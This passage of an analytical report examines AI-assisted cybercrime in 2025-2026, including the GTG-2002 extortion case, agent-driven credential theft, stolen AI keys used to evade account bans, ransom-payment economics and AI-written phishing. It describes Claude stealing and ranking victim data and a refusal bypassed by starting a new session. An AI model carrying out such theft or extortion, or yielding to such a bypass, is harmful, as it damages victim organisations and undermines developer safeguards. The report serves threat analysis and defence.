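### Whether anyone paid, and what the ban left in place

The biggest gap in the account is how much money the criminal made. Gizmodo reports that this is unclear, as is the number of organisations that paid. The same article opens by calling the scheme the "most extensive and profitable" one involving AI to date, but the claim about profit can't be supported without knowing the scheme's income.

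This gap may have been partly avoidable. Bitcoin transactions are public, so anyone who had the wallet addresses from the notes could have looked for incoming payments. A payment would not always identify the payer, but finding none would have been informative. In its report, Anthropic does not give the addresses or say whether it checked them, what happened when the deadlines passed, or whether any of the stolen data appeared online. It also does not mention warning the 17 organisations, although it says that in the espionage case it notified affected organisations where appropriate.

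Some of the news coverage made the outcome sound better than it was. Sriram's Reuters article, *Anthropic Thwarts Hacker Attempts to Misuse Claude AI for Cybercrime*, reported that Anthropic had "detected and blocked" hackers and that its systems had stopped the attacks. That is misleading for GTG-2002, because Anthropic banned the criminal after they had stolen data and placed ransom notes on victims' machines. AFP's *Vibe hacking puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals*, published in The Standard, more accurately reported that Anthropic's safeguards had failed to prevent the misuse.

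The ban cut off the criminal's access to Claude, at least on those accounts, but it could not recover the stolen files. The criminal also kept the plans and notes Claude had written. According to the investigators in the video, the campaign had left hidden ways back into victims' networks, which the victims had to close. The criminal could have continued negotiating or sold the data without AI.

Anthropic seems to have caught the campaign through what it calls "ad hoc threat hunting", meaning that investigators found it by looking for misuse, without an automatic alarm. The evidence is a passing remark in its account of another case. If so, this helps explain how the criminal reached so many organisations before being caught. The classifier that Anthropic developed in response could help with the next campaign, but it came too late for the first 17 targets.

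### Did one person do a team's work?

Anthropic argues that attacks like this would otherwise have required a team. Klein was more cautious, telling The Verge that one sophisticated person can now do what might have taken a team of sophisticated people. In its full report, Anthropic goes further, suggesting that an attack's complexity no longer reveals much about the attacker's skill, because AI can provide "instant expertise".

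These claims need different evidence. Klein's claim is about a skilled criminal getting more work done, and GTG-2002 fits it fairly well. The instruction file contained detailed attack methods, so the criminal either had the skills or got the methods from someone who did. The case is therefore poor evidence that a beginner could have done it. The attacker in the OALABS logs, who gave only vague instructions, is a much better example of AI replacing skill.

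Two security specialists quoted by The Standard disagreed along similar lines. Rodrigue Le Bayon, head of incident response at Orange Cyberdefense, expected AI to increase the number of victims by helping existing attackers do more, and did not expect a new population of hackers. Vitaly Simonovich of the security firm Cato Networks thought people who cannot program would become a greater threat, because chatbots could write malware for them. GTG-2002 is closer to Le Bayon's prediction. But his claim that chatbots would not directly create very sophisticated code has not held up well, since by September 2026 Anthropic was describing a group that had used Claude to find previously unknown flaws in a major security product.

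Schneier (2025), in *Generative AI as a Cybercrime Assistant*, called the August case scary and "a significant improvement over what was possible even a few years ago". A reader commented on the post that Anthropic might be overselling its agent's role, as AI vendors often do. The suspicion is reasonable, although Anthropic was also admitting that its safeguards had failed.

More detailed criticism came in November, when Anthropic published the espionage case. Kevin Beaumont, the researcher who had attacked the MIT Sloan ransomware figures, was among those who objected to the lack of technical indicators, and he added that the methods were all "off-the-shelf", according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Klein answered that Anthropic shares indicators privately with other companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former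 head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, welcomed the disclosure but wanted to know which tasks AI had speeded up compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in and where the model had made things up.

Easterly's questions also apply to GTG-2002. Software could scan the internet for weak machines long before there were coding agents, so Claude's scanning alone does not show that it replaced a person. The case for replacement is stronger for the work after the theft. Reading a church's donor records, estimating what the church could pay and writing a threat based on those records would ordinarily take a person, and Claude did this kind of work for victim after victim. Klein estimated that the espionage campaign would have taken a team of about ten, but Anthropic's August report gives no such estimate for GTG-2002 and no figure for the hours saved.

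Cheaper labour can also change which victims are worth attacking. In its 2026 report, Anthropic argues that autonomous AI makes once-marginal targets worthwhile because it lowers the cost of an attack while leaving the possible payoff largely unchanged. A church may be one such target. If so, comparing GTG-2002 with a team is slightly misleading, because a team with salaries to pay might not have attacked the church.

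The comparison is weakest for negotiation. If the criminal attacked all 17 organisations within a month, deadlines of two or three days could have overlapped, leaving one person to answer questions about proof, price and deletion from more than one victim at a time. The simulated summary includes negotiating advice, so Claude may have helped to prepare for these exchanges, but Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude took part in any.

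## Mass data theft by AI agents in 2026

The extortionist of August 2025 broke into organisations one at a time and had Claude read each victim's files. By 2026 some criminals were using agents to collect passwords and keys by the thousand, and were breaking into companies that hold data for hundreds of others. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes the largest of these thefts. Anthropic chose which cases to include and is the only source for most of their details, but Google and several security firms have investigated other thefts, which provides a check on its reporting.

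### The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates

Anthropic uses the label GTG-50014 for several clusters of criminals it suspects are ShinyHunters affiliates. The clusters had different tools and ways of working, but Anthropic judges from their methods and aims that they belonged to one operation.

One of them, a French speaker, looked for ways into companies through their mobile apps. Developers sometimes leave passwords or keys in an app's code, where anyone who unpacks the app can find them. The criminal used ten cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps, unpack them and search them for such secrets. A second system supplied stolen access tokens for GitHub, where many companies keep their source code. The two systems provided the initial access for most of the criminal's breaches that Anthropic confirmed.

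The 1.8 million figure measures how widely the criminal searched, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the apps contained a working secret. Much of the search was ordinary automation, because the criminal used an existing scanning program that can find secrets without an AI model.

Another affiliate broke into a software-as-a-service provider, a company that runs software online and holds its customers' data, and stole data belonging to roughly 200 of those customers. The affiliate also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 corporate tenants (a tenant is one company's separate area in a shared cloud service) in about 34 hours. A login token proves to a cloud service that someone has already signed in, so a thief who holds one can often get in without a password. Anthropic writes that AI agents did nearly all of this work, but it doesn't say how many of the tokens anyone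 later used.

GTG-2002 targeted its 17 organisations separately, while the affiliate got into one company and found the data of 200 others there, so much of the increase comes from the choice of victim. In another case, an attacker took data from thousands of organisations through a single provider, though Claude's part was apparently smaller. It helped the attacker understand the provider's systems, create powerful login tokens and build tools for copying data in bulk.

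The speed of the break-ins is better evidence of what agents add. One affiliate used a single stolen developer token to gain full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Another breach went from first access to bulk theft in hours. Anthropic gives no times for similar break-ins by the same people without AI, so the size of the gain in speed is unknown.

### From stolen logins to "pay or leak"

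Most of the affiliates' break-ins started with stolen logins. The affiliates searched apps and public code for them, and also phoned and emailed employees and tricked them into giving access. They tested each login automatically before using it, and graded what they had found by resale value. Inside a victim's network, agents used one working login to find more. The affiliates then copied the data to their own archives and created new logins so they could return after the victim changed its passwords.

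Operators usually gave Claude a general goal, such as finding out what a login gave access to, and left the details to it. Very often the operator did not understand the victim's systems. AI seems to have replaced the most skill in working out those systems, since every company arranges its data differently and an intruder would otherwise have to learn each arrangement. People still played a large part in choosing targets and making money from the data.

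A software provider is a good target for extortion because it holds both its own data and its customers'. The affiliates would threaten to publish or sell all of it. A provider that risks losing its customers as well as its secrets has more reason to pay.

The affiliates took more than a terabyte of data from one technology company, including hundreds of thousands of national identity numbers and millions of payment card records. They posted the data on a public website to press the company into paying a ransom. They also gained access to an airline's systems holding tens of millions of passenger records, but may not have copied the records. They told an energy company that they could control the electric-car chargers in its customers' homes, which may have been a bluff. Anthropic does not report that any of these victims paid.

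The attacker who took data from thousands of organisations claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards that companies pay to people who report security flaws in their systems. The claimed bounties were $2,000 and $5,000, from two companies that the same attacker had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, the victims openly paid the attacker money that looked like honest earnings. Anthropic has only the attacker's word for these sums, which are far smaller than a typical ransom. Some affiliates also sold stolen data, and one ran a shop for payment cards.

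### GTG-50020 and the AI companies

GTG-50020 is a Russian-speaking criminal who used to steal from hotel-booking and financial-technology platforms. This person took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it, either as a ransom or by selling it on criminal forums. That is three to five times the top of the range Anthropic gave for most of GTG-2002's demands. Anthropic doesn't report a payment or a sale, or say how much of the theft Claude carried out.

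GTG-50020 then turned to AI companies. The criminal tricked one company's automated system for evaluating AI into handing over the company's API keys for models from several developers, then used those keys to continue attacking that company and others. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, repeating a method that had worked once and adjusting it slightly for each target. Agents reduce the human time that such adjustments normally take. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the thirty companies lost anything.

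The criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. Anthropic says that its own systems were never breached and that the keys came from its customers.

In the cyber cases in Anthropic's report, criminals used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, which are less capable than the company's Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it says have safeguards that greatly reduce their ability to do harmful cyber tasks. The thefts therefore show only what criminals could do with the weaker models. GTG-50020 evidently thought the strongest models were worth a great deal of effort.

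### What other investigators found

News coverage of the ShinyHunters thefts mostly repeats Anthropic's figures. Better support comes from investigators who worked from other evidence.

Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* describes three unrelated operations that the security firm Gambit Security studied. In the first, a suspected ransomware operator used Claude Code in late June 2026 inside six organisations, including an Australian energy utility and companies in food services, manufacturing and property management. Gambit linked the operator, with medium confidence, to The Gentlemen, a group that supplies ransomware to the criminals who carry out the attacks.

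In one case, the operator already had access to the victim's systems but asked Claude which databases mattered most. Claude ranked the live production database and the store of client documents highest. It then prepared copies of two databases and transferred one to the operator's machine. This closely matches Anthropic's description of intruders who rely on the AI to understand what they have broken into.

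Claude did not reliably help with the thefts. At the utility, it tried to change the settings of a firewall, the device that filters a network's traffic, and the firewall became unreachable. Such an outage can alert the victim before the theft is complete. Claude also left descriptions and labels on victims' systems that could reveal the attack. In one intrusion, it refused to continue because nobody had confirmed permission to test a live system, but the operator got it to comply in a new session.

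Gambit's second operation, Zerofot, searched the internet for files that organisations had exposed by mistake. The operator used AI mainly to build tools, creating the scanner with Codex and Claude Code. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026, Zerofot collected 2,975 working keys and logins from 1,742 machines, or about 36 machines a day. This is firmer evidence of theft than the count of 1.8 million apps, because Zerofot tested each login with the service it belonged to.

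The third operation, RAGE, hijacked servers to mine cryptocurrency. AI appears to have written much of its software, and a DeepSeek model advised the operator on running the hijacked machines. Mining could earn money without a victim agreeing to pay. The operation could also lead to data theft. In one case, the operator found a login for a victim's cloud account and searched that account for more.

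In September, Gambit reported a larger theft. Ofonagoro (2026), in *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records*, writes that one operator used agents to automate more than 100 attacks, broke into 27 organisations and stole over 600,000 card records. If each attack had a different target, at most about a quarter succeeded. Ahmed (2026), in *Open-Source AI Agents Breach 27 Companies, Steal 600,000 Credit Card Records*, adds that the agents were open-source and installed skimmers, programs that copy customers' card details, on retail sites.

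On 8 September, Google Threat Intelligence Group described a criminal who used a system of several agents to steal thousands of logins in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026). Morris explains in *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* that the criminal had first broken into a cloud environment, then used an AI coding chatbot to build and run the campaign. The six hours included building the campaign as well as stealing the logins, so a defender who expected days of preparation before a mass attack would have had almost no warning.

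*Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) covers Google's 16 November claim and reports that the attackers' tools gave up stealth for speed and left noisy traces. Whether the attack was the first depends on how much human direction "fully automated" allows, since Anthropic had described largely autonomous attacks a year earlier. The noisy traces are consistent with Gambit's findings and give defenders a chance to notice an attack if they can react fast enough.

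Some of the most dramatic claims have much less evidence behind them. In November the security specialist David Kennedy said that an AI-driven attack had stolen a company's data and encrypted its files in 14 minutes. International Business Times UK's *'Living on Borrowed Time'* (2026) describes the incident as unverified. It may have happened, but it can't yet be used as evidence of how fast agents work.

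### Stolen AI keys and the limits of bans

Several of these criminals stole API keys for AI models along with other data. According to Anthropic, stolen keys give a thief something to sell, free computing and cover, all at once.

Stolen keys to AI models have an established market. Thieves sell them to brokers, who supply resellers. The resellers offer cheap access to the models and replace each key when it is used up. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that a criminal group Google calls UNC6780 collects logins for AI tools and sells them to other groups. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 advertised discounted Claude access but secretly passed customers' requests to a different model. It also stole the customers' Anthropic logins to sell to other resellers.

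Free access to AI models matters more to criminals as they move from chatbots to agents, because many agents working for days use far more computing than a few questions do. Anthropic's report describes an activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and related organisations entirely on stolen keys. The hacker tracked 42 targets and broke into at least 14.

A stolen key hides the thief because the account data point to the key's owner. The activist added to this cover by spreading requests over several stolen keys, where they mixed with the owners' normal traffic.

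All this weakens account bans, the developers' main remedy. Banning a criminal's own account forces the criminal to find new access, but a stolen key belongs to a victim's account, and closing that account could shut down an innocent company's products. The developer or the owner can cancel the key instead, but only after someone notices the theft, and a thief with a supply of keys can move to another. GTG-50020 switched to a victim's keys automatically. The ShinyHunters affiliates, who can take over a company's cloud systems in three hours, kept one stolen key working for about three weeks.

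Attackers can get around a ban with cloud logins as well as keys. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an attack in late October and early November on Perplexity, an AI search company. An agent working almost entirely by itself tried to steal cloud logins that would give access to two of the newest frontier models. It used more than 40 disposable accounts and about 290 proxies (computers that hide where traffic comes from), so that no single account showed the whole attack. The attack on Perplexity failed, but related attacks obtained cloud logins at two other companies.

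Criminals can also use openly available models, which they can run without the developer being able to ban them. The Hacker News' account of Google's September report mentions a China-linked group suspected of running such a model on computers it had broken into.

Developers can still detect attacks by scanning traffic automatically, whichever key is used. If they warn the key's owner quickly, the owner can cancel it and look for the break-in that exposed it. Anthropic advises companies to guard AI keys as carefully as the logins to their live systems. This is sensible, but it leaves part of the defence to thousands of customers, some of whom have already published their keys by accident.

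### Are smaller firms now worth attacking?

If Anthropic is right that cheaper attacks make marginal targets worthwhile, more small firms would be exposed to attack. *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026) draws the same conclusion from Anthropic's cases. Neither Anthropic nor Shao gives data on victims' size before and after criminals began using agents.

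To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a small firm has a one-in-ten chance of paying a $20,000 ransom, so attacking such firms brings in an average of $2,000 each. If a break-in takes $3,000 worth of skilled labour, the criminal loses money. If agents reduce that to $300, the criminal makes $1,700 before other expenses. But if negotiating, collecting the payment and laundering it cost an average of $1,800 per victim, the total is $2,100 and the attack still loses money. The argument therefore depends on the cost of the whole crime, while most of the evidence for cheap automation concerns the theft.

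How much time AI saves attackers is uncertain too. Gambit also studied attackers using Aurora ransomware, who ran Claude Sonnet through a coding agent called Cursor against ten victims in April and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations*. Many of the agent's commands failed at first. Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, told Reuters that AI probably made the attackers "30, 40, 50 percent faster", according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. If 50 percent faster means doing 50 percent more work per hour, each attack takes a third less time. That would make some firms just below the threshold worth attacking, but not a great many. Sela's figure is a rough estimate for one group, and the most automated thefts in Anthropic's report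 probably saved much more time.

If agents make data theft easier, extortionists could even shift towards larger victims. A criminal who has time for only five negotiations a month can use agents to break into fifty firms and then pursue the richest five. More small firms would lose data, but few of them would receive a demand.

The argument is stronger for thefts that need no negotiation. The 600,000 card records in Gambit's September case average about 22,000 for each of the 27 organisations, and a thief can sell cards from a small shop without the shop's cooperation. An attacker who breaches a supplier can also take small firms' data without deciding that each firm is worth attacking, as may have happened to some of the 200 customers in the ShinyHunters case.

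Opportunistic attacks don't need AI. The security firm CloudSEK (2026) recovered the files of a Russian-speaking Aurora affiliate who broke into more than twenty organisations in nine countries between April and July 2026. The affiliate seemed to take whatever access was available, and CloudSEK found active use of Cursor, an AI code editor, only in the final weeks. A varied list of victims is therefore weak evidence that AI has changed who gets attacked.

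CloudSEK's files also show why the most convenient data, the victims' names that extortion groups publish on leak sites, would mislead researchers. Only four of this affiliate's victims, roughly one in five, had appeared on Aurora's site. Companies that pay quickly may never appear there. If small firms pay sooner than large ones, a count of leak-site names would miss the small firms that the argument is about.

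Testing Anthropic's claim properly would require a list of victims, including those who paid quietly, with each firm's size, the date of the attack, the demand and the amount paid. It would also require data on which attackers used agents and how many hours people spent on each victim, from the break-in to the laundering. Insurers and incident-response firms have some of the data on victims, and AI developers have some of the data on attackers. If Anthropic is right, the typical victim of groups that use agents should be getting smaller, and at a faster rate than the typical victim of other groups. A similar decline in both would suggest some other cause.

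## Getting extortion victims to pay

Extorting an organisation over stolen files earns a criminal nothing unless the organisation agrees to pay, and most now refuse. AI agents have made the theft faster, but a victim's decision depends mainly on what it thinks it would get for paying.

### How a victim decides

When criminals encrypt a company's files, the company may lose days of business restoring them, even if it has good backups. Veeam, a backup-software company that owns the ransomware-response firm Coveware, describes two casino companies that were attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. The comparison still comes up in meetings with ransomware victims, but it is a poor guide to cases where criminals only steal data, because copying files doesn't stop a company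 from operating.

When the criminal has only copied data, the victim has to weigh the harm of publication against the chance that paying will prevent it. Paying is less attractive because the victim may be legally required to disclose the theft anyway. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) points out that a payment rarely removes the obligation to notify regulators and others.

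The kind of data matters too. Hinton (2026), in *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*, reports that tracked payments to ShinyHunters averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. The security firm GuidePoint had confirmed no payments at all from a campaign by another group, Clop, which had named about 71 victims. Clop had taken mostly engineering files, which create less regulatory pressure than customers' personal data. (The $600,000 covers only victims who paid, so it doesn't show how many refused ShinyHunters.)

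Insurance can make victims more likely to pay by reimbursing the ransom, or less likely by covering the cost of recovery. GuidePoint, many of whose clients have policies, says insured and uninsured victims may decide differently.

Some victims hire a professional negotiator, who asks for proof of what the criminal holds, buys time for the investigation and tries to lower the price. According to Intel 471's *Ransomware negotiations*, talks typically last from several days to a week or two. The victim has to trust the negotiator with sensitive facts, such as how much it can afford. *Ransomware negotiator jailed for 70 months after he just helped infect victims* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a negotiator who betrayed that trust by secretly working for the attackers.

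### Why a promise to delete data is hard to believe

A victim who buys a decryption key can test it at once, but one who pays to have stolen data deleted must trust that the criminal hasn't kept a copy or passed one on.

In February 2024 police raided LockBit, then a major ransomware group, and found data that the group had promised to delete. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that many advisers had recommended paying LockBit, reasoning that it had a financial incentive to keep its promises. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole customer records from Klue, a market-intelligence company. Someone reportedly paid to have the data deleted, but a separate criminal group had samples of it and the victims' names, and the threats continued.

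A victim's payment may not stay secret. In October 2026 an unidentified source leaked the internal chats of Silent Ransom Group, a Russia-based gang that steals data without encrypting it. The chats identified several victims who had paid to keep their incidents quiet.

Victims of encryption attacks can also pay without recovering their data. *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* (Cawley, 2026) describes JADEPUFFER, an AI-run attack that lost the data it had encrypted, so paying would presumably not have brought the data back.

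### How many victims pay, and how much

Coveware publishes quarterly payment figures from the cases it handles. The table uses its reports for 2026, including Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) for first-quarter payments and Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026) for payment rates in the first two quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Share of all cases that ended in payment | Median payment | Average payment |
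|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 23% | $300,750 | $680,081 |
| April to June | 19% | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| July to September | about 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |

The payment rate was 36% as recently as the second quarter of 2024. For data theft alone, it fell to 15% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest Coveware had recorded. Both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but Coveware considers this normal variation.

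The payment rate for cases with encryption must be higher than the overall rate, because that also includes cases of data theft alone. If half of the second-quarter cases had involved only data theft, for example, the rate for the other half would have been 23%.

The median and the average can move in opposite directions because a few very large payments raise the average. In the second quarter, Silent Ransom Group collected large sums from law firms, so the average nearly tripled even though the median halved. The sample is also small. Coveware's percentages for victims' industries and sizes in that quarter are all multiples of 1/99, which suggests it counted 99 cases. At a payment rate of 19%, about 19 of those victims paid. With so few payments, a jump in the median from $150,000 to $400,000 doesn't mean much.

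Veeam acknowledges that Coveware's casework is not a representative sample, and the bias could go in either direction. Coveware advises clients to assume they won't pay, which probably lowers the measured payment rate, but organisations with trivial incidents are unlikely to hire it, which probably raises the rate. The casework also excludes victims who quietly pay without specialist help.

Payment rates were quite different in other samples. GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and just under 21% of the clients paid, down from 50% of 18 clients a year earlier. These samples are small, so the drop is from nine payers to about six. Paubox's *Why 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay last year* quotes a Verizon figure that implies about 31% were willing to pay in 2025. Sophos' *State of Ransomware Report 2026* (2026), which is based on a survey, found that 48% paid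 among organisations whose data criminals had encrypted. The Sophos figure is a poor basis for estimating what a data thief earned, because it covers victims who had lost the use of their files.

### Chatbots and AI-written threats

Criminals were advertising AI negotiators by mid-2025. That June, someone on a Russian-language crime forum launched GLOBAL GROUP, a ransomware service whose customers, called affiliates, carry out the attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Group Uses AI Chatbot to Intensify Pressure on Victims* reports that victims who opened the service's negotiation page found a chatbot designed to automate the conversation and apply psychological pressure. Affiliates could watch the conversation and take over.

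Picus Security examined GLOBAL GROUP's systems and chat transcripts, so the evidence is more than an advertisement. The transcripts include demands of around $1 million and escalating threats to publish data. But the magazine's account doesn't distinguish the chatbot's messages from those of affiliates, or report that any of these victims paid. Picus Security says the chatbot lets the group negotiate across time zones and languages, which is a reasonable inference from its design but wasn't measured.

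Negotiators gave mixed accounts of attackers' AI use in IT Brew's *Ransomware actors pitch automated chatbots* (2025). Grayson North of GuidePoint had seen messages that felt written by a language model but had not yet encountered a negotiating chatbot. James Turgal of the security firm Optiv said a few groups were already using one. North's impression is weak evidence even that AI drafted the messages, since people can't reliably recognise AI text by feel.

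By November 2026 the practice had spread somewhat. Coker (2026), in *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following “Stagnant” Few Years*, reports that some groups have used chatbots for the initial stages of negotiation. None of these accounts describes an AI agent that bargained with a victim and agreed a price. In the leaked Silent Ransom Group chats, which run from August 2025 to September 2026, the gang's members haggle over multimillion-dollar payments themselves, according to Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*. (The "agents" in that title are people.)

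Lawyers at the firm Kennedys, interviewed for Snape (2026), *Ransomware’s new AI tactic could inflate cyber claims*, said they had seen established ransomware groups send victims AI-generated analyses of their legal risk. These documents purport to identify the stolen data and the penalties the victim could face. One cited the maximum theoretical fines without accounting for the type of data involved or factors that might reduce the penalty. The lawyers had started seeing such analyses only in the previous couple of months, and said the tactic was not yet widespread.

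The Kennedys lawyers could not tell how the criminals had produced the analyses, or whether the criminals had the documents they described. An AI can write a plausible list of what a hospital or law firm holds without reading any stolen files. But a detailed threat can also help the victim, because if it mentions particular folders, investigators know where to look.

AI could also weaken a common negotiating tactic. North's team sometimes tells a criminal that the client is a small family business that doesn't have a million dollars. That might persuade a criminal who is only guessing at the client's wealth, but it is less likely to work on someone like GTG-2002, who had Claude read the victims' financial records before setting the demands.

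### What a campaign might earn

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of an extortion campaign's income:

income = number of victims × share who pay × average payment

If GTG-2002 demanded $75,000 to $500,000 from each of its 17 targets, its demands totaled between $1.3 million and $8.5 million. It would have collected that much only if every target paid in full.

Coveware's latest exact payment rate for data theft alone is 15%, which lowers the estimate to between about $190,000 and $1.3 million, from two or three paying victims. This still assumes that all 17 received a demand and that nobody who paid negotiated a discount. Chance matters a lot with so few victims, and if each had an independent 15% chance of paying, there would be about a 6% chance that none did. The 15% also comes from Coveware's clients in 2026, who may not resemble the churches, hospitals and government bodies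 that GTG-2002 attacked in 2025.

Multiplying the number of victims who paid by an average payment gives GTG-2002's total income only if the average comes from similar demands. Coveware's average of about $1 million doesn't fit, because it is twice the most GTG-2002 demanded. The median doesn't work either, because multiplying it by the number of payers doesn't give the total.

The next table shows what could happen if AI let a criminal reach ten times as many victims. The numbers are invented, apart from the 17 victims and the 15% rate.

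| Victims | Share who pay | Average payment | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 15% | $200,000 | $510,000 |
| 170 | 15% | $200,000 | $5.1 million |
| 170 | 5% | $200,000 | $1.7 million |
| 170 | 1.5% | $200,000 | $510,000 |
| 170 | 5% | $50,000 | $425,000 |

An attacker who extorts ten times as many victims makes more money unless lower payment rates, smaller payments, or both cut the average income per victim by at least 90%. This calculation leaves out the work of dealing with victims. Hinton cites a case in which one attacker used hundreds of AI agents to break into print-management servers at 395 organisations, including at least 11 within 26 seconds. Those figures count only break-ins. Had the attacker tried to extort all 395 organisations, each negotiation could have taken a week or more.

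The extortion group Clop has run several mass data thefts, each through a flaw in widely used software. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first campaign, in 2021, which affected more than 100 organisations and probably earned tens of millions of dollars. A later theft, through the file-transfer program MOVEit, affected over a thousand organisations, so Clop needed only 2.5% of them to pay to match the number of payers that 25% of 100 would give. But *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for the British defence think tank RUSI, mentions signs that Clop had trouble managing so many victims.

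The wider figures suggest that more attacks don't always lead to more payments. TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge* reports that the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis found 50% more ransomware incidents in 2025 than in 2024 but roughly the same number of payments. If both counts are right, the share of victims who paid fell by about a third.

### Can AI raise the payment rate?

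The argument that AI can help get victims to pay starts from the difference between Clop's engineering files and the personal data that ShinyHunters steals. Some data frightens victims much more than other data, and AI can find it quickly in a large archive. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) gives an idea of what such data might be worth. The gang allegedly collected $207 million from 27 law firms in six months, or about $7.7 million per firm. Chainalysis linked some cryptocurrency addresses in the leaked chats to the gang's known extortions but could not verify everything in the chats.

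Silent Ransom Group reportedly relied on phone calls, impersonation and people who walked into offices. It also chose victims whose business depends on keeping clients' secrets, such as law firms. AI might help a criminal find the most damaging document in an ordinary company's files, but it can't make that company as vulnerable to exposure as a law firm.

AI also makes weak and false threats easy to produce. A criminal can send a frightening legal analysis to a company after stealing very little, or nothing. If many do, victims and their lawyers will learn to take such documents less seriously, including the accurate ones. Coveware already sees fatigue among large companies, some of which have had the same data stolen more than once in a year through different suppliers. It says that companies learn how little paying achieves after going through the experience once.

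Extortion groups that attack many organisations don't always have low payment rates. Coveware's *Insider threats loom while ransom payment rates plummet* (2025) describes Akira, a ransomware group that attacks as many organisations as it can and makes relatively low demands, yet gets paid more often than average. Akira is a poor precedent for mass data theft, though, because it encrypts files and its victims may be paying for a decryption key they can test.

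Lyne and MacColl doubt that AI will change the business much while existing methods remain profitable, because criminals already have access to more victims than they need. Bob McArdle of the security firm TrendAI, whom Coker quotes, expects AI to make ransomware considerably more profitable from 2027. But he expects part of that growth to come from selling stolen data, which wouldn't require more victims to pay.

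The sceptics have the better case when extortion relies only on stolen data. Victims refuse to pay largely because they can't verify that the data will be deleted, and a better-written threat doesn't change that. Ray Umerley, Coveware's security chief, tells company boards to ask whether payment would change the probability, timing or severity of future harm. AI can make the harm look worse without showing that payment would reduce it.

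AI-written threats are most likely to work on victims who have never faced extortion before. Coveware finds that first-time victims are especially prone to loss aversion, the tendency to fear a loss more than they value an equal gain. Lawyers at Kennedys warn that the AI analyses arrive when investigators may still be working out what happened. If AI agents do extort many small firms that have no experience of it and no specialist to call, more of those firms might pay than Coveware's figures suggest.

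## Phishing for credentials and payments

Unlike extortion victims, phishing victims usually don't know they are dealing with a criminal. Phishing for logins or payments requires choosing the recipients, writing the messages, building the fake pages and the mail system, sending the mail, collecting what the victims hand over, and using it.

### Choosing recipients and writing to them

The most detailed cases reported by AI developers involve two groups of accounts that OpenAI banned in 2025, and neither group was clearly trying to make money. The Chinese-language group, which OpenAI calls "Phish and Scripts", was interested in Taiwan's chip industry and American universities and think tanks, which suggests espionage. The other group wrote in Korean and resembled North Korean hackers, though OpenAI did not attribute it. Its draft emails, often about cryptocurrency, posed as messages from government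 bodies or financial services and were much like those that criminals write when phishing for money.

The Chinese-language group had ChatGPT write short, formal, polite emails in Chinese, English and Japanese from invented academics, conference organisers and industry contacts. It then asked for small changes, such as a different tone or a word more common in the recipient's region. ChatGPT removed the clumsy language that many people take as a sign of phishing, but the group left implausible contact details in the signatures. OpenAI concluded that the group worked faster and made fewer language errors, but gained no new capability.

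There is less evidence of AI choosing the recipients. The Chinese-language group's unconfirmed plan for DeepSeek was to have software read web pages, list people to write to and draft something likely to interest each one. A North Korean group used Google's Gemini to gather public information and profile valuable targets, according to Cloud Wars, which drew on a February 2026 Google report. In that report, Google Threat Intelligence Group described the benefit to attackers as increased productivity. By May it was writing of the "industrial-scale application" of AI models, but that phrase covers every kind of attack, and phishing had become slightly less common among the accounts Anthropic banned.

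### Building pages and sending mail

The Korean-language group also used ChatGPT to work on convincing login pages and copies of CAPTCHAs. Many phishers can rent such pages and tests instead of building them.

The case of Tycoon2FA, a phishing rental service, suggests that hosting may limit this trade more than the ability to build good pages. Microsoft led an operation against the service's infrastructure in March 2026. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape Q2 2026 trends and insights* (2026) reports that emails linked to the service fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in late 2025 to 1.2 million in June, and that no single competitor had replaced it at a similar scale. If building good pages were the main obstacle, AI should have helped a competitor fill the gap quickly. Tycoon2FA seems to have struggled more with hosting, after losing a provider that had made its pages hard to scan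 and take down. The relief may have been temporary. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), covering July to September, reports a sharp rise in email phishing at the end of that period and a recovery in phishing pages hidden behind human-verification tests, a type Tycoon2FA had once dominated.

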